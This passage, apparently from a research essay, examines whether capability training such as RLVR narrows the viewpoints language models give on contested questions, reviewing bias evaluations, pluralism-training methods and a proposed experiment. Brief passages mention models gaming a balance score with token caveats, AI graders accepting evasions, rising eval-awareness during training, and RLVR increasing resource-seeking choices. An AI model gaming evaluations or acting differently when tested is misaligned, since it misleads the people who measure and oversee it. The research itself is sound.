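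A fall in the score would be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found that when Opus 4.8 wrote persuasive essays for both sides, it was more likely than Opus 5 to attach disclaimers to only one of them. A developer could correct this by training the model to add a disclaimer to the other essay, which would raise the opposing-perspectives score, or to drop the disclaimer, which would lower it. Either change would make the model more even-handed for reasons unrelated to its ability in mathematics.

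Evaluating models partway through training could separate some of these effects. Anthropic saves copies of its models at various points, but the evaluations in its Fable 5.1 card are of the final versions unless Anthropic states otherwise.

The rise counts against the prediction that chatbots will inevitably mention fewer opposing views as they become more capable. Whatever capability training did to Opus 5, Anthropic still released a model that acknowledged opposing views more often than its predecessor did.

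### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's testing in October 2025 also found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of the company's previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* (2025) identifies three kinds of behaviour that the test covers: expressing personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional language, and covering a contested topic from one side. Only the last directly affects how many views a user hears. A model could improve on the test as a whole by no longer claiming to have opinions, or by staying calm when the user is angry, and still present the same arguments as before.

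The article also criticises OpenAI for never defining bias. That is a fair objection to a claim of objectivity, but a precise definition might not settle much. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and that very different measures could give different results.

GPT-5 has the same confound as Claude. OpenAI presents the work as part of a Model Spec principle, "Seeking the Truth Together", so the test measures something the company was trying to improve. GPT-5's lower bias shows that a more capable model can do better on OpenAI's chosen criteria, but it does not show what training in mathematics and code contributed.

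### Is acknowledging the other side a formality?

An essay in favour of stricter gun laws might contain one sentence such as "Although critics cite the Second Amendment, the evidence favours regulation." The sentence acknowledges an opposing view but doesn't explain it.

Anthropic's scoring method makes this a serious objection. According to the documentation in *political-neutrality-eval*, Anthropic's published code for the test, the grader rates hedging and caveats from 1 to 5. Anthropic then converts the grader's result to a yes or no, using a probability cut-off of 0.5. The score is therefore the share of responses that pass, regardless of how much they say about the other side. If one sentence is enough to pass, an essay with a single caveat counts the same as an answer that explains all six viewpoints on gun control, and a model could go from 59.5% to 75.8% by adding such a sentence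 more often.

The grader may be stricter than this, and some of the newer answers may well present the other side properly, but the percentages alone can't show whether either is true. They also depend somewhat on which model does the grading. When Anthropic compared the scores that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models, the correlation was 0.86 for even-handedness but 0.76 for opposing perspectives, the lowest of the three measures.

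AI graders can also mistake a polite evasion for balance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude, as a grader, marked such pairs down. The same leniency would also inflate any measure of whether an answer considers other views.

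### What outside tests find

A small outside test gave results similar to Anthropic's. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports a test of 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts on Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two models from other companies. A judge model from outside Anthropic rated the two Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. With so few pairs, even 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate between about 81% and 99%. The site says that its test differed in design from Anthropic's and that it found no pair count, grader or margin of error for the 99% score. In repeated trials, it found stronger evidence of uneven answers from GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, though it retested only one Claude pair.

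Meta reports that Llama 4 takes strong political positions less often than Llama 3.3, but Llama 4 was the least even-handed model in Anthropic's comparison and refused the most requests. A model can therefore meet its developer's standard of balance but not a competitor's. This could happen if Llama 4 avoids stating its own opinions but helps one side more than the other when users ask for arguments.

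Changing the format of a question can remove almost all of a model's balance, as the yes-or-no questions did in *Confirming Our Biases?*. A model that acknowledges the other side in an essay may still choose a side when the format encourages it.

The most useful outside check would be to ask people with opposing views whether the newer answers represent them. Anthropic relies on AI graders because they are quick and consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two graders can agree and both be wrong about how an answer reads to the people it describes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' AI judge was wrong in this way about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

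## Can a model be trained for both?

A model can probably be trained for both, but no experiment has fully shown this yet. Researchers would need to make one model more accurate on checkable tasks and find that it presents at least as many views on contested questions as before. Studies of four training methods each provide part of this evidence.

OP-GRPO, from *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewards a model for covering several views in one answer. MultiRole-R1, from *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, adds a reward for diversity to the usual reward for accuracy. Puri and colleagues reward a model for giving several correct answers at once. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to teach a model to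 answer from a perspective named in the prompt.

| Method | Models | Change in views | Ordinary capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP-GRPO | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-8B | Coverage score of Qwen3-8B: 21 → 47 | Not measured |
| MultiRole-R1 | Three distilled R1 models (7B to 14B), Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on opinion questions whose answer depends on the role: 37% → 51% | School mathematics: 83% → 91%; competition mathematics: 63% → 69% |
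| Puri and colleagues, compared with single-answer RLVR | Qwen3-8B | Correct share of three diagnoses: 62% → 79%; no contested questions | Accuracy of one answer: programming 29% → 49%, trivia 19% → 19%, diagnosis 50% → 42% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Llama's accuracy in applying a stated value: 62% → 81% | None in the main results |

### Paying for a second view

OP-GRPO starts from a collection of everyday situations, such as whether a Christian should drink alcohol, each with at least five perspectives. The model first imitates 16,000 examples that list several perspectives and then summarise them in a paragraph. During reinforcement learning, each response earns up to 1.5 points for covering the perspectives, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for correct formatting.

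The coverage points rise in steps. A response earns 0.3 for covering any of the reference perspectives, 0.6 for at least 20% of them, 0.9 for 40%, 1.2 for 60% and 1.5 for 80%. Suppose the reference list for a question about gun control contains six views and the formatting is correct:

| The response lists | Coverage | No repetition | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One view from the list | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
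| Two different views from the list | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| One view from the list, stated twice | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| One view from the list and one invented view | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Five views from the list | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| All six views | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Giving a second view raises coverage from 1/6 (17%) to 2/6 (33%), which adds 0.3 points to the reward. If three of a model's four attempts give one view and the fourth gives two, the average reward is 0.875. The fourth attempt scores above that average and the others score below it, so training makes the fourth more probable and the others less so. A reward based only on the final verdict would give all four attempts the same score if they reached the same verdict.

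The table also shows two weaknesses in the scoring, which gives no credit for the sixth view and no penalty for an invented one. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity alongside coverage for this reason, and they add that the reference list depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. Here a language model wrote the original perspectives, people reviewed them, and another model added more where the list was short.

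One of the paper's sample answers looks padded. Asked whether to steal from a corrupt government and return the money to the people it robbed, the trained model lists 13 perspectives. They include both "rule of law" and a "duty to uphold the law", and a worry about the privacy of public officials that few people would raise.

A model scores coverage by estimating whether an answer expresses each reference perspective, using situations from the same collection as the training data but not used in training. The reward and the test therefore both favour answers that resemble the same kind of machine-written list. The gains were smaller on an adjusted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, which uses real people's opinions. Training raised Qwen2.5 3B's score by 72% on the first test but only 10% on the second, compared with asking the untrained model for several perspectives. The second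 test still relied on an AI judge to look for a matching view, rather than asking people whether they felt represented.

Part of the rise from 21 to 47 may also come from the prompts. The untrained model had to answer in a single paragraph, while the trained one was asked for a "structured comprehensive analysis". But explicitly asking the untrained model for several perspectives only raised its score to 27, so training probably caused most of the rise.

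The paper reports no test of mathematics, code or general knowledge. The models may well have kept these abilities after learning the new habit, but the results can't confirm it.

### Accuracy and diversity in one reward

MultiRole-R1 has a model invent roles with conflicting opinions and reason as each of them. The researchers join three of these lines of reasoning into one chain of thought and fine-tune the model on 2,700 such examples. Reinforcement learning follows, with a weight δ between 0 and 1:

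reward = δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity

The training questions covered social stereotypes, international opinion surveys and ethical dilemmas. None were mathematical, yet all four models improved at mathematics.

Most of that improvement didn't come from the diversity reward. Adding it to training that rewarded only accuracy raised scores by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points on school mathematics and by 0.5 to 1.4 on competition mathematics. The competition test has only 30 problems, so even a 1.4-point gain is less than half a problem. One model lost about 2.5 points on both ethics and common-sense questions. Still, the diversity reward didn't lower any model's mathematics scores, so these results don't show a trade-off between diversity and mathematical reasoning.

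The models may have improved at mathematics because of majority voting rather than open-mindedness. On questions with one right answer, the method takes a majority vote among the roles' answers, which can correct occasional mistakes.

The evidence about views is less direct, because the diversity reward measures variation in wording and sentence structure. Its scores agreed well with the researchers' own diversity ratings of 60 outputs, but the researchers didn't count the views in the final answers. In a more relevant result, on the opinion surveys, one model became less likely to reach the reference answer at least once in five attempts when trained with a reward for accuracy alone, but more likely when trained with the diversity reward. On these questions, then, the usual reward narrowed the model's reasoning and a modified one prevented this.

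Other methods have combined quality with variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewarded differences in meaning and improved both pass@1 and pass@k on competition mathematics. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports more varied reasoning, summaries and stories without a loss of quality. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six reasoning tests to 51.3, compared with 50.0 for a similar method without a diversity reward. However, their "diverse" answers are rewordings of one reference answer. These results make it less plausible that accuracy requires uniform answers, but they don't show what happens to opinions.

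### Rewarding several answers at once

Puri and colleagues ask a model for three different answers in one response and give it a point for each that is in the answer key. If appendicitis and a kidney stone would both explain a patient's symptoms, a model that lists both earns two points, while ordinary RLVR gives one point for either. In a second version, the model also states how confident it is in each answer and loses points when its confidence doesn't match the results.

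Over 30 answers per patient, the multi-answer model gave about eight different diagnoses, while the ordinary RLVR model gave about four. The share of correct diagnoses was also higher for the multi-answer model, so the extra diagnoses weren't all wrong.

With this method, however, the first diagnosis on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% when the ordinary RLVR model gave a single diagnosis. (This measure must use a stricter standard than the answer key, since 62% of the ordinary model's diagnoses were in the key.) The ordinary model also fell to 42% when asked for three diagnoses, so the drop seems to come from writing a list. A developer might avoid it by asking for a list only when one is useful.

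The large gain in programming is less impressive because the baseline, single-answer RLVR, was weak. It scored 29%, while the untrained model scored 34% when asked for three programs.

To use this method on contested questions, someone would have to list the acceptable views. Surveys can supply such a list. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give each survey answer as often as the American public does. On unseen questions, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The trained models remained coherent on other tasks, but one trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative ability.

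### Answering from a stated perspective

Zhang and colleagues used the same all-or-nothing reward as RLVR for mathematics, but made the right answer depend on a perspective. In one task, the model reads a scenario, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life. It must classify the value as supporting the action, opposing it or doing neither. In the other task, it predicts which answer to a survey question is most common among a group such as liberals.

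On the first task, RLVR raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 62% to 81%, compared with 77% for SFT on the answers alone. On the second, accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. Rewarding one right answer can therefore make a model better at representing different perspectives if the right answer depends on the perspective. But a model can score perfectly on the second task by attributing the majority's opinion to every liberal, including the many who disagree.

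The researchers also conclude that RLVR encouraged the model to consider several perspectives in its chain of thought. They read 20 chains of thought from which another model had failed to infer the final answer, and all 20 contained phrases such as "on the other hand". But they don't report how often such phrases appeared before training. On that dataset, the other model could infer the answer about 77% of the time both before and after RLVR, so the reasoning may have been just as two-sided before training. On the survey questions, the rate fell from 79% to 70%, which fits their interpretation better.

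### How much can prompting and sampling recover?

The easiest remedy is to ask for several views. This raised Qwen3-8B only from 21 to 27, but GPT-5.4 reached 39 with the same request. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim and colleagues asked five frontier models for varied essays, and each model produced about half of the human writers' arguments.

Verbalized sampling asks a model to give probabilities with its answers, but the probabilities may add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 84% of the valid answers to simple questions with this method when it could give up to 50, and 90% when the prompt just asked for all the answers. Prompting also doesn't always restore the variety that tuning removed. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, the tuned models' stories remained much less varied than the base models', whether the prompt asked for one story,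 for ideas first or for several stories at once.

A user can also ask the same question repeatedly. But if the model gives a view 5% of the time, 20 answers have only a 64% chance of including it, and few users would read that many.

Raising the temperature makes less probable answers more common. In Jo's study, choosing the best single temperature for all questions cut the distance to public opinion from 0.22 to 0.17, about half the reduction that fine-tuning achieved. But temperature can't change which options are more probable than others. If a model gives a higher probability to cutting education spending and most people prefer raising it, a higher temperature only brings the probabilities of the two answers closer together. Higher temperatures can also produce nonsense, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that diversity scores are misleading when many outputs are poor.

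A more direct method, for developers who have the base model, is to copy some of its layers back into the tuned model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that this increased variety on open-ended questions with several correct answers, while keeping most answers correct. It still helped when combined with verbalized sampling.

#### Combining models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the main model unchanged. Six smaller models, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media, comment on a question, and the main model summarises their comments. For the two main models tested, this improved the coverage of values by 28% and 50% over the best alternative. Simply telling the models to reflect diverse values worked less reliably and often produced a rigid "on one hand, on the other" answer.

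The main model's parameters do not change, so it remains as good at mathematics as before. A developer could consult the six advisers on contested questions and use the main model alone for algebra. A system of several models can therefore already combine accuracy with wider coverage, though some answers require running all seven models. The range of viewpoints it covers still depends on whose writing the developer chose for the advisers.

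### Restoring an ability or changing a default

Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but should stop when it learns that the user is vegan. Their recognition training restored much of this ability to adapt, with little change to the default. Zhang and colleagues' RLVR also trains the ability, as does *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), which is designed to keep a model responsive to information in the prompt. Spectrum Tuning predicted answers better than the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other.

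None of these would necessarily help someone who asks about gun laws and doesn't think to request another view. OP-GRPO addresses that case by training models to list several perspectives without being asked.

Dierking and colleagues propose a different way to change the default. The developer chooses how often each position should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the model's answers close to those proportions. For the car-free streets, the target could be the residents' split of 50%, 30% and 20%. In theory, this changes only how often the model takes each position. Among the answers that oppose any change, for example, training would still favour the better ones as strongly as ordinary RLHF does. In their experiment, the method increased the reward on one cultural value while moving the model's positions on another closer to the target. The reward was not for solving problems,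 so the result isn't evidence about capability. The method controls answer spread rather than coverage.

### Do these results refute a necessary trade-off?

In MultiRole-R1, the same models became better at mathematics and at giving the answers that different roles would give. Gains in accuracy therefore don't have to come with a loss of that ability, which comes close to refuting the claim that a trade-off is necessary. There is no complete counterexample for covering different viewpoints by default, because the researchers who trained models to do this didn't test their capability.

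Training that improves both accuracy and coverage could still involve a smaller trade-off. Suppose it raises a model's mathematics score from 80% to 90% and its coverage from 30% to 40%, but the same effort spent only on mathematics might have raised that score to 92%. Developers would then have to decide whether the wider coverage was worth two points in mathematics. MultiRole-R1's comparison with accuracy-only training found no such loss in mathematics.

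The models in all four studies were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Part of what they learned may have been how to list views at all, which larger models can already do on request. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on the adjusted benchmark when asked for several perspectives, slightly above the best OP-GRPO model's 0.428. Frontier models also go through far more capability training, which could produce a conflict that doesn't show up in short runs. The closest evidence at that scale is the rise in Claude's opposing-perspectives scores, but that rise combines the effects of capability training and training for balance.

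## What evidence would confirm or refute a trade-off?

A laboratory could settle much of the question by training several copies of one model that differ only in their capability training, then asking people how many views each copy presents. Comparisons of released models can't isolate the effect of capability training, because developers change many things at once and often train for balance separately. Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, but researchers have used most of its parts. Anyone can run a limited version on models that are free to download.

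### The copies to train

All the copies should start from the same base model. The laboratory would first give this model a short round of SFT on everyday examples so that it can answer questions, leaving out contested topics and worked solutions. It would then train six copies of the resulting model, without any preference tuning or training in political balance.

| Copy | Training | Main comparison |
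|---|---|---|
| RLVR | Mathematics and code, with a reward for correct final answers | Random reward |
| Random reward | The same problems and number of attempts, with rewards handed out at random | Starting model |
| Two teachers | SFT on reasoning traces from two models | Plain text |
| Ten teachers | SFT on traces from ten models, with several teachers solving each problem | Two teachers |
| Plain text | SFT on the same amount of ordinary text, of the kind the base model learned from | Starting model |
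| Mixed | RLVR on the same problems, plus contested questions with a reward for covering several views | RLVR |

The random-reward and plain-text copies show how much a model changes just because training continues. But Ettinger and colleagues point out that random rewards can raise a base model's scores as much as real ones if the model has already seen the test problems. The laboratory should therefore choose a base model with public training data, exclude any test problems that appear in that data, and check that the random-reward copy hasn't become more accurate.

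The laboratory could train the mixed copy with the coverage reward from *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. It should also train every copy at least three times with different random seeds, since two runs of the same training procedure can produce somewhat different models.

### What counts as equal training?

When only one of two copies of a model trains on reasoning traces, a laboratory can give both copies the same examples or the same amount of text, but not both. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model from Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities. Both copies trained on the same 3.48 million conversations, with the same visible answers, but only one also saw the reasoning traces. That copy trained on 10.2 billion tokens and the other on 4.4 billion.

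Matching SFT with reinforcement learning is harder still, because reinforcement learning also uses wrong attempts. In the experiment from *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), the model made 39,623 correct attempts and 98,641 wrong ones. A copy of the model trained with SFT on the same number of correct solutions would have been trained on less than a third as many attempts.

Saving checkpoints throughout training avoids much of this difficulty, because the laboratory can then compare copies at the same accuracy as well as after the same number of tokens. It should also decide beforehand how much a copy must improve for its result to count, such as 20 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. Otherwise it might repeat the problem with Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which kept most of the spread in their answers but learned little.

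Testing only the first and last checkpoints could miss changes that later reverse. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tracked a different behaviour, how often Olmo 3 chose actions that would serve almost any goal, such as acquiring resources. The rate was 25% after SFT, rose to 46% at step 200 of RLVR, and ended at about 12%. Comparing only the SFT and final versions would have shown a fall and missed the rise. Early checkpoints matter most for SFT. When Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value dispute, SFT made that side dominant on nearly all unseen questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

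### What to measure

Each copy would answer every contested question twice, once without being asked for other viewpoints ("Should the government tighten gun laws?") and once when asked for them ("Set out the main positions people hold on gun laws"). People who hold each position would then rate how well the answers represent it, without knowing which copy wrote them.

Human raters are necessary because the effect could be smaller than an AI judge's errors. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced people's ratings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an AI judge's predictions, the model's coverage score rose by 0.10. An error that large could hide a difference of a few hundredths between two copies. An AI judge could still help the laboratory choose which checkpoints to show to people.

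*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which applies the same coverage measure to compromise statements on legislation, warns that longer texts could inflate the score. The laboratory should therefore collect both answers of any length and answers of about 200 words. If a copy covers fewer views only when length is unrestricted, training has probably made it briefer rather than less open. Its users would still see fewer views, but they might get the missing ones by asking for a longer answer. Raters should also check validity, as Wu and Bodhwani recommend.

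The laboratory would measure spread by sampling about 300 answers per question, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least once a position that the copy takes 1% of the time. To test disagreement prediction, it would ask every copy to estimate what percentage of people gave each answer in a survey. Using the same method for every copy ensures that a change of method can't create a difference between them.

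The experiment also needs settled questions, including some that many people get wrong, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. For both settled and contested questions, raters would count the positions that an answer presents as open possibilities. A good model presents several positions on a contested question such as gun laws, but only one on a settled question.

#### A measure that needs no judge

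Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, measured how strongly a model prefers one way of continuing a text over another. They gave models the beginning of a solution to a mathematics problem and two possible continuations, turned the model's probabilities for the two into shares p that add up to 1, and calculated

entropy = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0.69 for an even split between two continuations and 0.33 for a 90 to 10 split. Models trained with RLVR had lower entropy than models trained only on another model's solutions, even when the two continuations differed in approach and not just in wording. This is some of the better evidence that RLVR narrows a model's choice of methods as well as its phrasing, at least in mathematics.

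A laboratory could also give every copy the same half-written answer about gun laws and measure its preference between continuations that argue for different sides. Because the copies wouldn't write the text themselves, the length of their own answers couldn't affect the result. But this test wouldn't show what a copy would write on its own, so it could only supplement the human ratings.

### What each version of the claim predicts

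The trade-off may be unavoidable, it may come from training choices that developers could change, or it may not exist. Each possibility predicts different results for how models cover contested questions.

| Comparison | Unavoidable | Caused by training choices | No trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR against random reward | Lower coverage | Lower if the usual reward is a cause | Same or higher |
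| Two teachers against plain text | Lower coverage | Lower if narrow examples are a cause | Same or higher |
| Ten teachers against two, at equal accuracy | Little difference | Higher if narrow examples are a cause | Little difference |
| Mixed against the starting model, once it is as accurate as the RLVR copy | Lower coverage | Same or higher, if the added questions correct the cause | Same or higher |

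A single mixed copy would refute the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable if it matched the RLVR copy's accuracy and kept the starting model's coverage without using more computing power in total. Otherwise, the wider coverage might still have reduced accuracy.

Experiments of this kind can't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because an untested method might avoid it. But the claim would become much more plausible if ten quite different methods all lost coverage as they gained accuracy.

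The other measurements help to explain a loss of coverage, or show that something else has changed.

| What happens as a copy becomes more accurate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It presents fewer positions on contested questions but not on settled ones | It has become less open to reasonable disagreement |
| It presents fewer positions on both, in the same proportion | It has learned to commit to one answer, whatever the question |
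| It presents fewer by default but as many as before on request | Its default has changed, but its ability hasn't |
| It presents fewer by default and on request | It has lost the ability, or follows such requests less reliably |
| Each answer covers as many views, but repeated answers are more alike | It gives everyone the same balanced account |
| The random-reward or plain-text copy changes just as much | Continued training is the cause, not its capability goal |

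Suppose the average number of positions falls from 3 to 2 on contested questions and from 1.5 to 1 on settled ones. Both have fallen by a third, so the copy is no worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. The drop on settled questions is an improvement, because the copy no longer treats false claims as open possibilities. Users would still hear fewer views on contested questions such as gun laws, but the remedy would be teaching the model when to commit to an answer rather than making it less decisive in general.

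If the model expresses the missing views when asked, developers could fix the problem with a system prompt or a little extra training. The laboratory should test this with written answers as well as multiple-choice questions, because the two can give different results. Some of Dierking and colleagues' checkpoints no longer chose the requested side from two options but could still argue for it in their own words.

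If the views don't return, a recognition test can help explain why. The laboratory would show the copy two answers and ask which one defends gun ownership. A copy that can't identify that answer has probably lost some understanding of the position. If it can identify the answer but still doesn't write one like it, it may be refusing or ignoring the instruction.

### How many questions would it take?

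For two copies that answer the same questions, the number of questions needed is approximately

((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If we assume that the true difference in coverage is 0.04, and that the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25, the test needs (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.04)² = 17.5², or about 306 questions.

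Poole-Dayan and colleagues used 60 questions. Under the same assumptions, a test of that size would have only about a 24% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04. The difference would have to be about 0.09 for the chance to reach 80%.

| Assumed difference | Assumed standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 77 |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 159 |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 306 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 1,225 |

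The results for R1 and V3 on 15 political questions imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.18. Those questions divided people into unusually many groups, so one group made little difference to a score. On a question with only three groups, gaining or losing one changes coverage by a third, so 0.25 is a safer assumption for a broader set of questions.

Testing several pairs of copies also makes a false alarm more likely. If the laboratory made five comparisons and required a 1% significance level for each, it would need about 456 questions.

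Finding no difference would also be informative if the test had enough questions. With 306 questions, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.03 either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would make a loss of 0.04 unlikely. With 60 questions, the interval would extend about 0.06 either side, and a loss of 0.04 would remain quite possible.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough participants. With about 60 participants per question and three questions each, 306 questions would take roughly 6,100 participants, five times as many as Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited. Pay would come to about $40,000, assuming half-hour sessions at the $13 an hour they paid. Each participant in their study rated eight answers per question, which is enough to cover the default answers from the starting model and all six copies at one checkpoint. Also rating the answers given on request would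 roughly double the cost.

### Who decides which questions are contested?

Which questions the laboratory counts as contested could determine the result. If it includes the dinosaur question, a model that learns the facts will appear to lose a viewpoint. A model that drops one side of an unresolved moral dispute will appear to improve if the laboratory counts that dispute as settled.

One reasonable rule would count a question as contested if a survey found that at least two positions each had the support of 15% of the public, and most of a panel of experts agreed that the evidence didn't settle it. The dinosaur question might pass the survey, but it would fail the panel. Questions that divide the public but not the experts would form a separate group, because they are the most likely to cause arguments about the result. The laboratory should publish the list of questions before training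 starts, and repeat the analysis with thresholds of 10% and 25% to see how much the result depends on the threshold.

The results may also depend on where the public and the panel live. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, and a question that divides Americans may be close to settled elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani suggest letting the list of defensible views vary between groups of people. The laboratory could use panels in several countries and report whether each copy gains or loses coverage in all of them.

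None of this fully answers the objection, because whether a popular view is reasonable is partly a moral question that no survey can settle. People who disagree about whether a position deserves a hearing could accept all the experiment's results and still disagree about whether the model had become worse. A laboratory can at most state its rule and publish the ratings, so that others can apply a different rule.

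### Does a list of views go out of date?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that benchmarks have to keep up as public debate changes. This matters less for the experiment because the same people would rate all the copies at the same time. An outdated list could make every copy's score less meaningful without favouring any of them. One exception is that a recently released teacher model might pass on newer arguments to the copies that learn from it.

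The problem is more serious for a developer who wants to compare a 2028 model with a 2026 one. The developer would need to keep the older model, collect opinions again, and have the new participants rate both models' answers, because the old scores couldn't be reused. A published list of positions may also end up in training data. A model could then repeat those positions without becoming more open in general, which is a good reason to keep some questions secret.

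### Comparing checkpoints on philosophy

In August 2026, the Substack essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* proposed a related test that compares checkpoints from different stages of training. Its author suspects that heavy RLVR damages open-ended thinking, so a version saved earlier in training might be better at philosophy than the finished model. The author knew of no such evaluation, and none seems to have appeared since.

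The essay suggests testing models with questions that have a false premise, such as why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, which he did not, and with contested questions worded as if they had a settled answer, such as "Which moral theory is correct?" Philosophers would grade the reasoning rather than the conclusion, checking whether the model identified the false premise or misleading wording, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty.

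This would be a good addition to the main experiment because it tests the habit that RLVR is most likely to teach, answering a question as asked. The essay suggests grading a model's best attempt out of many, which would measure what the model can produce. Philosophers should also grade a randomly chosen answer, because a user normally sees only one attempt.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can agree on the quality of an argument more easily than on its conclusion, so graders who disagree about philosophy may still agree on how good an argument is. The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, politics, decision theory and other fields, which experts rated for strength, correctness and other qualities.

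One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique at or near 0 overall, because the premise only reports what she believes. They gave nearly full marks to a critique of the second premise, which can be true only if her moral beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of the first critique at 0.9 out of 1.

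Testing a series of checkpoints on the dataset would take little compute and would show whether RLVR makes a model better or worse at judging arguments. Among finished models, Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do better, while letting a model think first typically didn't help. But a model could judge critiques well and still present only one side to users. Some scores may also reflect a shortcut. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, so a model might mark them down because it recognises their style.

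### Which models would allow a test now?

Saha and colleagues note that developers of the most popular models rarely release the versions saved between training stages. Several open model families do include these versions. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the stages available for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and *Coopshift* (2026) uses base, SFT and later versions from seven families.

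| Models | Versions to compare | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8B and 70B | After SFT and after RLVR | The RLVR stage was short |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think, 32B | Successive steps of reinforcement learning | Some of the training was on general chat |
| BODHI's versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B | After SFT on solutions and after added RLVR | Trained for mathematics, so they may answer other questions poorly |
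| Tülu 3 8B; OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | After DPO and at the end | Earlier stages may have left little variety to lose |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Base, after SFT and after reinforcement learning | An older, specialised model |

Apertus 1.5 is probably the best place to start. Xu and colleagues applied RLVR straight after SFT, before any preference tuning and before the 8B model's training on a charter of values. All the rewards came from checking or running the model's output. The training set included 100,000 mathematics problems and about 37,000 programming problems, along with instruction following, puzzles and other tasks. A difference in coverage between the SFT and RLVR versions would therefore be fairly direct evidence about capability training. If there were no difference, that might be because the 8B model trained for only 480 steps and was still improving when the run ended.

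Researchers could study a longer training run by putting contested questions to the ten Olmo 3 checkpoints tested in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026). The paper explains that Olmo 3.1 Think shares its base model and training data with Olmo 3 Think, and differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. It measured how often the model remarked that it might be taking a test at checkpoints between steps 50 and 2,300, and found that the rate rose by about half on average.

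Some released series are unsuitable. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with public checkpoints from every major stage, but its reinforcement learning began with instruction following rather than mathematics or code. Researchers also need to confirm that each version came from the one before. The InternLM2 comparison in *Coopshift* required choosing between two similarly named base models, only one of which was the parent of the SFT version.

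Using existing checkpoints would save most of the computing cost. The additional reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their estimates. These models can't replace the full experiment, because none of the series includes a random-reward or mixed copy. But a laboratory could test them to see whether coverage falls during RLVR at all, and then decide whether the larger experiment is worth running.
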